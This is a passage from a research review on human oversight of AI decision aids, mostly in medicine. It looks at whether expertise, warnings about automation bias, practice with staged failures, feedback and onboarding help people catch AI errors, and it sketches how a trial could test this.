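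Four experts are too few to rule out a real difference. A larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), covered 140 radiologists and 15 diagnostic tasks on chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much AI assistance helped or harmed a radiologist. This doesn't settle whether experts catch more errors, since people can gain equally from an AI for different reasons. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* includes 11 studies of how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice. Experts followed the advice less often in four of them, and the other seven found no clear relationship.

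Part of the conflict may come from the word "expert". The endoscopy experts had about 15 years of practice and the non-experts about 10, but without the AI the experts were right in 71 percent of readings and the non-experts in 68 percent. With skill so similar, there was little reason to expect a difference in error detection. The breast-imaging residents differed much more. Even with a correct AI estimate, the seniors chose the right category of suspicion 88 percent of the time and the juniors 57 percent. If skill at the particular task protects doctors against AI errors, a hospital would learn more by testing how accurately a doctor reads X-rays unaided than by counting years of service.

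### Why an expert can still miss the error

Some errors lie outside the expert's knowledge. A doctor who reads X-rays superbly cannot see from one image that a software update has changed what a score of 50 means. According to TechDispatch, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsuitable chemotherapy, particularly for rare cancers and unusual patients, and many oncologists did not understand the system well enough to challenge it confidently. (TechDispatch's source is a blog post, so the case is only an illustration.)

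An expert may also see the AI's error and then doubt what they saw. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports a concern that clinicians treat AI as an authority because it has learned from so much data, and so may reverse a correct decision. Doctors in the heart-sound experiment reversed correct decisions when using a system they believed to be highly accurate. Telling them that the system's accuracy had dropped would probably have helped them more than extra practice with heart sounds.

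### How much must a doctor know about AI?

*Digital Education for the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* argues that health professionals need to understand, interpret and critique what AI models produce. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight increasingly requires technical competence, including an understanding of how models behave and go wrong. Leroy and colleagues want AI literacy training to accompany any clinical use of AI. None of their participants had formal education in AI, and some were confused by the slider that set the tool's strictness, a setting that changed the suggested diagnosis.

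Van Voorst, by contrast, argues that a few short courses cannot turn clinicians into judges of algorithms when learning medicine itself takes years. She draws on discussions with 121 doctors and nurses and 35 ethicists and software engineers, and on fieldwork in hospitals in six countries. One professor asked her whether a weatherman understands the algorithm behind the forecast. AI also changes so fast that clinicians would have to keep retraining, though hospitals already lack time for patients. A Dutch cardiologist told her that colleagues attend the courses to tick a box while thinking about the next patient. She argues that the training also creates a false sense of security, while responsibility for the tool's mistakes shifts from its makers to the clinician.

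This is good evidence of how the demand feels to clinicians, but it does not measure whether those with AI training catch more errors. The two sides also partly mean different things by "knowledge of AI". A doctor who knows that a tool misses small pneumothoraces on portable X-rays can use that fact without knowing how a neural network computes its score.

The dilemma in *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) shows which kind of knowledge is useful. An endocrinologist sees a harmless cyst in a patient's thyroid, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification and risking liability if the tool was right. Knowing how often the tool mistakes cysts for cancer would help with this patient much more than a course on machine learning. Even perfect information about the tool, however,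 would not answer Toro-Tobon and colleagues' objection to making clinicians the final guarantors of safety at all.

### Dividing the competence across a team

One person need not have every ability. Real-time and systemic oversight can be separate jobs, as in the medical example in *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025). Faas and colleagues likewise distinguish experts in the field from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. *Digital Education* discusses a proposed medical specialty, "Clinical AI", whose members would continually review and recalibrate models.

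Suppose the X-ray tool normally marks 10 percent of images, but after an update it marks only 6 percent. A doctor who reads 20 X-rays in a night would see an average of 1.2 boxes instead of 2, and could not tell that drop from chance. A specialist who counts 1,000 images a week would see about 60 boxes instead of 100, and chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 20. The specialist would still have to find out whether the tool had begun to miss cases or had stopped raising false alarms, which takes someone who can read the images.

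With this division, the doctor no longer has to watch for drift or check calibration, but still has to judge the patient, decide whom to believe and act, because the specialist is unlikely to be there at night. Cırıl and colleagues note that in Türkiye a general practitioner or a trainee may be the only person making decisions on a night shift, so the least experienced doctor may have to oversee the tool alone. The specialist's findings help that doctor only if they arrive as a usable instruction, such as "ignore the score on portable X-rays until further notice". The specialist also has to be told when the doctor overrides the tool, and may otherwise never learn of errors visible only at the bedside.

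## Does teaching people about AI and its errors improve their oversight?

Teaching people about automation bias can make them follow fewer wrong recommendations, but in the clearest experiment it did not help them notice problems the system failed to flag. Physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. That trial had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the course helped. A general warning may also just make people more willing to override the AI, which adds errors when the AI is usually right.

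Telling people about errors takes much less time than letting them practise on errors. A warning takes a minute and a course a few days, and an organisation can give both to all its staff before a new system arrives. Lawmakers have put some faith in this approach. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament called for oversight "based on appropriate training", among other safeguards, to overcome automation bias. The AI Act itself calls only for awareness of the bias.

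### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments that she designed with Kathleen Mosier and others in the late 1990s. Students used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while they watched a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. A computerised aid announced most of these events and told the students what to do. The researchers explained to the students that the aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges were always right.

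The first experiment compared students with and without the aid. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct information was on the screen. The aid was still useful overall, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

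These students underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating afterwards that it had announced about 81 percent of events when it had announced 94 percent. So people can think a system is less reliable than it is and still fail to check it. The more bad directives students thought the aid had given, the fewer errors they made. This doesn't show that doubt protected them, because they may have come to doubt the aid after catching its mistakes.

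The second experiment tested instruction directly by varying what the researchers taught 144 students about the aid. Of these students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The last column of the table is the author's conversion of the averages.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Share not followed |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 | 36% |
| You must check the aid's directives | 3.31 | 45% |
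| You must check them, and here is how automation bias causes errors of commission and omission | 2.59 | 57% |

The full lesson reduced errors of commission, but students who received it still followed more than two in five wrong directives, minutes after hearing about this mistake. Instruction had no significant effect on errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Neither kind of error became less common when a second person helped monitor the screen, or when the word "Verify" appeared with every directive. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports the same difference between commission and omission.

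The effect on commission errors is less certain than Skitka's paper suggests. The paper reports an $F$ of 12.8, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. By our calculation, the reported averages and spreads imply an $F$ of only about 3.8, if a third of the 96 individuals and pairs received each form of instruction. That is enough to distinguish the full lesson from the mildest instruction, but not from the order to check, so the explanation of automation bias may have added little to that order.

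### Why the lesson did not reduce omissions

When the aid tells a student to press a button, the directive itself can remind the student of the lesson, and the student can check the directive against the gauge. When the aid misses an event, nothing reminds the student of the lesson, so the student has to watch the gauges constantly while also steering.

Checking every directive from the aid would have taken much less effort than catching every gauge that entered the red zone. The aid issued 94 directives in the first experiment, so a student could have checked them all with 94 glances. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone, so to be sure of catching every case, a student would have had to look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or about 400 times over the roughly 67-minute experiment.

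Students without the aid watched the gauges closely enough to miss almost nothing. Students with the aid could presumably have done the same, but they had stopped watching because the aid seemed to be doing it for them. Skitka attributes omission errors to this loss of vigilance. Knowing about the tendency did not reverse it, perhaps because people have to keep deciding to look long after the lesson has ended.

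Radiologists face the same asymmetry. A lesson on automation bias gives them a reason to question each mark the tool makes, but an unmarked scan gives them no particular mark to question, so they have to search the whole image as if the tool did not exist. A fixed search routine, or enough time to complete one, may prevent more omissions than a better explanation of why they occur.

Skitka also tested whether people who make errors of commission see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane with two engines. A computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing, and the students had to choose which to shut down. They chose 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On average they favoured neither source, and when one was more reliable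 they usually followed it. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges.

If that is right, teaching should aim to get people to check the evidence, since they use it sensibly once they have it. But the students in the imaginary plane read the evidence in plain words, with a percentage attached. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment listened to every recording but did not trust what they heard, so telling them to check would not have helped.

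### Teaching people how accurate they are

The imaginary plane also shows that, under ideal conditions, a tutorial on accuracy can help people follow the better source by teaching them how reliable each one is. But one of the sources is the overseer's own judgement, and few people know how accurate theirs is.

In an invented example with yes-or-no answers and independent errors, an AI is right 80 percent of the time. An overseer is right 70 percent of the time but believes the figure is 90 percent. When the two disagree, the overseer thinks there is a 69 percent chance that the AI is wrong, and so overrides it. The true chance is 37 percent. A tutorial that corrected the overseer's estimate of their own accuracy would lead them to defer to the AI in these cases, which would improve decisions on average.

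A second overseer might instead be right 90 percent of the time but believe it is 70 percent. This person defers to the AI when they should override it. A general lesson that people overestimate their own competence is good advice for the first overseer but would make the second's decisions worse. To help both, the tutorial would have to use each person's own results.

Even a perfectly tailored tutorial teaches overseers only whose answer to favor in general when they disagree with the AI, not when to make an exception. After such a tutorial, the first overseer would accept the AI's answer in every disagreement, including the 37 percent in which the AI is wrong.

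### Physicians who had taken an AI course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more recent randomised trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. This training was far more than a warning, and the work on prompts probably involved some practice.

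Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual diagnostic resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. Half of the physicians received the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know the physicians' groups then scored their reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

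| | Original recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the loss in reasoning score runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points. The loss is an average that includes the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the others lost nothing, those who used it lost about 40 points on the cases with errors. The 28-point and 40-point figures are the author's arithmetic and depend on these assumptions.

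The trial shows that wrong advice can considerably worsen the performance of physicians who have had substantial AI training. It does not show that the training failed because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so nobody knows how much worse untrained physicians would have done. If untrained physicians had lost 30 points, the course would have prevented about half of the loss, but if they had lost 14, as the trained physicians did, it would have prevented none.

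The study also had no group without access to the model, so it is hard to say how much of the loss was due to automation bias. Physicians given the original recommendations probably benefited from good advice. A physician who recognized an error and ignored it would still have lacked that benefit, and might have scored lower without being misled.

Other recent work leaves the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 physicians, again all trained in AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a chatbot exercise. Any improvement after such a programme could come from the exercise rather than the lecture.

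Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to accept plausible advice when unsure. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If the tendency is general, a course on how language models work would leave most of the problem unsolved. Sánchez also notes that training and other measures aimed only at reducing bias in diagnosis have brought inconsistent benefits, and that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as biases do.

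### More suspicion is not more skill

Suppose a hospital warns its radiologists about automation bias. Their detection rate rises from 60 to 80 percent, but the warning also makes them doubt correct outputs, and their false override rate rises from 3 to 8 percent. The table applies these rates to 1,000 yes-or-no outputs from an AI that is wrong in 5 percent of cases. For comparison, the last column shows a lesson that raises the detection rate without making the radiologists doubt more correct outputs. The rates are invented, and the author calculated the results from them.

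| | Before the warning | After the warning | After a lesson that improves only detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors missed | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 28.5 | 76 | 28.5 |
| Errors after review | 48.5 | 86 | 38.5 |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 2.13 | 2.25 | 2.72 |
| Threshold ($c$) | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

The AI alone would have made 50 errors. The radiologists made slightly fewer than that before the warning and many more after it. Their sensitivity barely changed, but their threshold for overriding the AI fell sharply.

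The hospital sometimes wants a lower threshold. The warning prevents 10 missed errors but causes 47.5 spoiled outputs, so it is worthwhile if a missed error is more than 4.75 times as bad as a spoiled output. It would also reduce total errors if the AI were wrong in more than 20 percent of cases.

In the trial of trained physicians, half the recommendations in the second group were wrong. Errors were so common that the course could have raised physicians' scores just by making them more suspicious.

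Suspicion can help people tell correct directives from wrong ones when it leads them to a conclusive check. In the flight simulator, a student who doubted a directive could look at the gauge and know at once whether it was right. A suspicious student who always checked would have rejected the wrong directives and still followed the correct ones. The lesson may therefore have improved discernment in that task, but Skitka does not report how often each group rejected correct directives, so we cannot confirm this from the experiment.

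A radiologist who doubts a faint mark on a scan has no quick way to settle the doubt. General warnings about AI errors are therefore most likely to help in jobs where checking is quick and conclusive, and are riskier where a second look gives only another impression.

### Warnings about particular cases

A warning about a particular case can help distinguish right outputs from wrong ones if it appears more often when the AI is wrong, whereas a general warning applies equally to both. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of case-specific warnings with 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again deliberately put errors in three of the recommendations.

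Half of the physicians saw two additional cues. One was the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, meant to give them realistic expectations. The other was a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating for each recommendation, which averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

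Both groups had AI training, so the gain came from the cues. It suggests that the course had left room for improvement and that physicians could use information about which recommendations to doubt. The result is more encouraging than those of earlier experiments in which an AI displayed its own uncertainty, possibly because the ratings in this trial came from other models. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped.

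Using deliberate errors may also make the traffic light look more effective than it is. The researchers altered ChatGPT's advice, and other models might easily detect an alteration that none of them would have produced. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, models trained on similar data may make the same mistake and show a green light. Half the recommendations contained errors, so a traffic light that only made physicians more suspicious could also have raised the average score.

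### What instruction changes

Attitudes are the easiest thing for a course to change, but they are a poor measure of whether it has worked. Raees and Papangelis argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, because someone can trust a system and still reject its bad advice, or distrust it and follow it anyway. The students in the flight simulator followed a system they distrusted. A survey showing that staff are more aware of automation bias after a course therefore gives little evidence about their detection rate and none about their false override rate.

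General warnings probably act mainly on people's threshold for rejecting the AI's output. This is an inference, because none of the trials described here measured both how often trained and untrained people caught errors and how often they overrode correct outputs. It is consistent with Beck and colleagues' finding that AI sceptics caught more errors but also overrode more correct figures. A warning that "the AI is sometimes wrong" also applies equally to every output, so it doesn't help people tell which ones are wrong.

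To improve discernment, a lesson has to include information that distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, for example, gave people instructions about one specific weakness of an AI system, and those people worked better with the AI. The hospital example shows why such a lesson could succeed where a general warning fails. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 outputs concern portable X-rays, these contain 25 of the AI's 50 errors, and the hospital tells its radiologists this. The radiologists then adopt the suspicious rates (80 and 8 percent) for the portable X-rays and keep the old ones (60 and 3 percent) for the rest.

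| | No warning | General warning | Warning about portable X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught, out of 50 | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 28.5 | 76 | 32.25 |
| Errors after review | 48.5 | 86 | 47.25 |
| Sensitivity over all outputs ($d'$) | 2.13 | 2.25 | 2.35 |

The radiologists now catch more of the AI's errors while spoiling few additional correct outputs. They have learned when to doubt the AI, though they are no better at reading X-rays. The total number of errors falls only slightly, because the lesson helps only with errors that fit the pattern it describes. If the AI's errors were spread evenly over all kinds of image, there would be no pattern to teach. A software update could also make the lesson false without anyone telling the radiologists.

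An organisation that wants to know whether a course works could train a randomly chosen half of its overseers first, then give both halves the same mixture of right and wrong outputs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting each change in the general warning example, each group would have to judge about 80 wrong outputs to detect a rise in detection from 60 to 80 percent, and about 320 correct ones to detect a rise in false overrides from 3 to 8 percent. These numbers are the author's estimates from the usual formula for comparing two rates, which assumes that each judgement is independent. One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so a real test would need more judgements.

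The usual short test with a handful of cases is far too small for this, particularly for measuring the false override rate. A realistic error rate makes the test even longer. At 5 percent, each group would need to review 1,600 outputs to encounter 80 errors. It would also be worth repeating the test some months later, because Skitka's students started work straight after their lesson, while it was still fresh.

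## Does practice with failures and feedback improve oversight?

People who practise with an aid that sometimes fails check it more and catch more of its errors, at least for the next few hours. In experiments with a simulated control task, participants got better at catching only the kind of failure they had practised with. Those experiments were too short to show whether the gains would last several months or survive a software update. Teaching people where a particular AI system goes wrong can also make them more accurate with it, but in one study only about half of those taught worked out where it went wrong.

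### Meeting a missed alarm in training

Skitka's lesson on automation bias did not reduce errors of omission. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing automation failures works better than being warned about them. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom was later excluded, monitored a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure and other values within limits automatically until a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a response. Students could check the aid by clicking on a tank, flow meter or graph to see the true reading for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks, which divided their attention.

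The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. They then practised with it for an hour on ten faults. For half of the students, the aid handled all ten correctly. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two faults, and the experimenter told the students every 20 minutes which faults they had detected, to make sure they noticed the aid's failures. In the test, 14 faults occurred over 100 minutes. The aid missed the 10th and the 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

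| | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had seen the aid miss faults during practice looked at the readings about a third more often while it reported nothing. They were also much more likely to notice the first fault it missed afterward. Judging by the percentages, eight of these ten students seem to have noticed it, compared with two of the eleven others. The groups were small, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance ($p < 0.01$). Both groups had heard the warning, so the gap shows what practice added. However, those who practiced with failures also got feedback on them, and people might learn less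 without it.

The group that had only heard the warning caught up after the aid failed once during the test, learning almost as much from that failure as the others had from practice. The main advantage of training may therefore be that the first surprise happens where it does no harm, whereas a radiologist who learns about unmarked bleeds from a real case may harm a patient by missing one.

### Each kind of failure needs its own practice

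Practice with missed alarms did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis, and it did not make them check the earlier, correct diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups looked at about 60 percent of the readings relevant to each of those earlier diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues report that Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse pattern in 2006. In that experiment, the aid gave some students wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it could fail. The students who had received wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings more often while the aid reported no fault.

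The same three researchers published a journal paper on training with failures in 2008. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that about 21 percent of the 24 participants in the 2008 study, or about five people, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. Those who had experienced failures in training checked the diagnoses more fully, but five people are too few to show whether the training also made participants less likely to follow wrong advice. In the experiment with missed alarms, which used much the same task, the figure was 74 percent. This large difference is a reason not to treat either figure as typical.

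Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for people to learn about one function at a time, because they can trust an aid appropriately only if they can tell its reliable functions from its unreliable ones. Students who experienced missed alarms had correctly learned that the alarms had failed and the diagnoses had not. The drawback is that an organisation can stage only the failures it has thought of.

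Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every function of an aid and the ways each can fail. For the tool that reads head scans, this would mean practising with bleeds the tool misses and harmless spots it marks as bleeds. If the tool also drafts reports, radiologists would need practice with faulty drafts too.

### People can check and still not notice

Researchers use "complacency" to mean checking an aid less than the task requires. It often causes errors of commission, but some people look at all the evidence and still follow the wrong advice. Training could eliminate complacency without preventing their errors.

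Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied both problems with 88 students and a newer version of the same simulation. The researchers told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, and then a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

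| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One earlier failure seems to have protected students against another of the same kind. The overall result is barely statistically significant, with a $p$ of about 0.05 on an exact test of these counts (the author's calculation). After two hours, the groups differed by one student. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, so the gap may have shrunk by chance. Still, the experiment gives little evidence that the protection against wrong diagnoses lasted two hours.

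Over the four half-hour blocks, students who had met an early failure looked at 97.4 percent of the readings needed to verify a correct diagnosis, while the others looked at 92.0 percent. The first group's trust in the aid fell after the failure and then slowly recovered, but they kept checking.

Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at every reading they needed. The other five had looked at everything that proved the aid wrong, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen, a pattern Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

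Manzey and colleagues found similar behaviour in another experiment, in which 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis even though 11 of them had looked at all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading that did not fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no extra time, which suggests that they were looking at the readings without paying attention to them.

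Training that rewards checking could therefore teach people to open the right screens without thinking about what is on them. A hospital that monitored only which images its radiologists opened would miss this problem. A better exercise, which none of these experiments tested, might require students to report the nitrogen flow and say whether it fits the diagnosis before they can confirm the repair.

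*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, concludes more pessimistically that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. The experiments with staged failures do not contradict the claim about practice if "simple practice" means more time with a reliable aid, which gives people no reason to check. Staged failures reduced errors in some tests but did not prevent all of them, so the claim about training is too strong only if it means that training has no effect.

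None of this shows how training affects false overrides. Bahner and colleagues and Reichenbach and colleagues recorded how much students checked and whether they followed wrong diagnoses, but did not report how often students rejected correct ones. Like the gauges in Skitka's flight simulator, the readings could show whether a diagnosis was right, so more checking would not necessarily have led to more false overrides.

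### Feedback at work can teach the wrong lesson

Overseers also learn from feedback at work, which often covers only some of their decisions. Suppose a hospital follows up every scan on which the radiologist overrides the AI, but none on which the two agree. As in the earlier invented example, the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the radiologist catches 80 percent of its wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 10 percent of its correct ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the radiologist overrides 40 that are wrong and 95 that are correct.

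The feedback would then show that 95 of the 135 overrides, or 70 percent, were mistakes. The radiologist would not be told about the 10 errors they missed. The obvious response is to override the AI less often.

That lesson is useful if all errors count the same, because this overseer overrides too readily, but it is dangerous if the outputs are scans marked as clear and a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the radiologist becomes so reluctant to override that the detection rate falls to 37 percent and the false override rate to just under 1 percent. Total harm then rises from 195 units to about 320, even though nearly all complaints about false alarms have stopped.

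For the feedback to be representative, the hospital would also have to follow up a sample of the scans on which the radiologist agreed with the AI. It can also plant errors to give the radiologist more feedback on misses, but it needs to label them as tests so that the radiologist doesn't overestimate how often the AI fails.

### Teaching people where the AI fails

Staged failures show people that a system can go wrong. A more targeted approach is to find the cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and teach them about those cases before they start work. This introductory training is called onboarding.

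*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does this with selected examples. It assumes that a person starts with some rule for when to rely on the AI, and that each teaching example changes this rule only for similar cases. Let $g_0(x)$ be the person's original choice for case $x$, either to rely on the AI or not. Let $r_i$ be the choice that the person learns from teaching example $x_i$. After teaching, the person's choice is

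$$g(x)=\begin{cases} r_i & \text{if } x \text{ is close enough to its nearest example } x_i,\\ g_0(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A designer can use a model like this to estimate how an example would change people's later decisions and choose the examples that should help most. For instance, a doctor who sees the X-ray tool fail on one portable image may become more careful with other portable images but still trust the tool on the rest. If the model is right, a few well-chosen examples won't change how the doctor handles cases very different from them.

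During onboarding, people make predictions on the chosen examples in a setting that resembles the real job and receive feedback. The researchers tried this with crowd workers, then tested them on randomly chosen cases. About half of those who were taught correctly identified where the AI failed, and these people performed better. Some of their advantage may have existed before the teaching, since people who are quick to spot a pattern may also be better at the task.

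Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to make the lesson easier to grasp by putting it into words. Their method has four steps:

1. Represent each case as a point in an embedding space, a mathematical map on which similar cases lie close together.
2. Search the map for regions where people's past behaviour should change, for example because they relied on the AI when they should have ignored it.
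3. Have a language model describe each region in plain words, refining the description over several rounds by contrasting cases.
4. Teach people the resulting rules during onboarding.

In user studies on object detection and question answering, Mozannar and colleagues found that the method can make human-AI teams more accurate. A written rule also has a practical advantage over a set of examples, because an experienced overseer can read it and object if it makes no sense.

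How much a rule helps depends on how common the cases it covers are and how much more accurate the alternative is. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 X-rays are portable, the tool is right on 60 percent of these, and doctors judging alone are right on 85 percent. If the doctors currently follow the tool on all 100, a rule to judge portable images themselves would produce 25 more correct answers.

If only half of the doctors learn the rule, the average gain is 12.5 correct answers per 1,000 images, but the other half gain nothing. A hospital could identify them by testing each doctor afterwards on new portable images. It would also need enough past cases with known answers to discover the region, and there may be too few for rare conditions.

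### When nobody knows the right answer

Feedback and onboarding both require someone to know which outputs were wrong, which is often impossible in child welfare decisions. Kawakami and colleagues (2023) developed training for such decisions. Trainees practise weighing an AI system's predictions against what they know of a case.

Suppose a system gives a family a high risk score because of old reports about the parents. The social worker knows from a phone call that the children now live with their grandmother, but this is not in the system's data. Overseers can practise asking what information the system could not have had, and whether it matters in the case at hand. Learning to ask this might help them catch failures that never came up in training, so it is a promising way to build a more general skill.

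The skill is hard to score, however. If the social worker closes the case and no further report arrives, the children may have been safe, or they may have been unsafe without anyone noticing. A trainer can judge whether the social worker used relevant information and gave sound reasons. This feedback is useful, but it does not measure a detection rate, and it could reward people for explaining their decisions well rather than for making good ones.

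### Do the lessons carry over to new failures and new systems?

Experience with an aid can make people's checks narrower as well as more efficient. Manzey and colleagues found that students gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential for confirming a diagnosis. They still looked at more than 90 percent of the essential ones, so they saved time without losing much protection. But those readings were essential for diagnosing faults the students knew about, so checks narrowed in this way may miss an unfamiliar fault.

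Students also checked diagnoses less completely when the fault was complex. To verify these diagnoses, they had to operate a control and watch what happened, as well as look at readings. Practice with errors that are visible at a glance may therefore prepare overseers poorly for errors that take several minutes to find.

A software update can make a correct lesson harmful. Suppose doctors have learned to ignore an AI tool on portable X-rays because it reads 60 percent of them correctly and they read 85 percent correctly on their own. An update then raises the tool's accuracy on these images to 96 percent. Doctors who still ignore it will get 11 fewer right per 100 than if they accepted its answers, whereas before the update they got 25 more right.

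Gaube and colleagues list ever shorter cycles between development and deployment as one reason AI is difficult to oversee. Whoever approves an update would have to test the lessons overseers learned from the old version against the new one and tell them which to drop. A general habit of checking would be more likely to stay useful after an update, but it takes time on every case, so it is the first thing overseers give up when their workload rises.

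### A trial that could settle the question

Remedies that sound sensible often fail when researchers test them. Raees and Papangelis classed the effect of interventions on appropriate reliance as positive in seven of the experiments they reviewed, negative in five and absent or not explicit in six, with some overlap between categories. A convincing trial of practice with failures would need working overseers, assigned at random to three groups:

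| Group | Ordinary introduction and warning | Three hours of practice | Failures and feedback during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Yes | No | No |
| Smooth practice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failure practice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing people who practiced with failures and feedback to people who practiced on a system that never failed would show what the failures and feedback add to time spent with the system. Comparing the second group to an untrained group would show whether practice without failures makes people worse at oversight by teaching them that they don't need to check.

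To test whether the practice transfers, the researchers could collect four kinds of mistake that the system has really made. Each person in the failure-practice group would practise on two kinds, chosen at random, and then be tested on all four. If people improved only on the two kinds they had practised, they would have learned about those particular failures. Improvement on the other two would be evidence of a more general habit.

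Half of each group would take the test immediately and the other half six months later. Nobody should take it twice, because the test is also practice with failures. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the group without failure practice caught up after missing a single fault. For the same reason, overseers should get no feedback during the test. If the system changes during those six months, a separate test on the new version would show whether what overseers learned on the old one still helps.

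The test should have a realistic error rate. If the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, an overseer who reviews 200 outputs will see 10 errors. Five would be of kinds the failure-practice group had practised, and five of kinds it had not.

If practice raises the detection rate from 60 to 75 percent, the trial would need about 42 overseers per group at each test date to have an 80 percent chance of finding this improvement in the practised kinds alone. This is the author's estimate, and it assumes a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same person.

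But that trial would be too small to detect some harmful side effects. If the same practice raises the false override rate from 3 to 5 percent, then for every 1,000 outputs, overseers will spoil 19 more correct ones and catch at most 7.5 more errors. To have an equal chance of detecting this rise, a trial would need about 157 overseers per group at each date, or about 940 in all. Having each person review more outputs would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the 157 to about 150. A smaller trial could find a clear rise in detection and no significant rise in false overrides, even if the training increased the total number of errors.

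## Does relying on AI wear away the skills that oversight needs?

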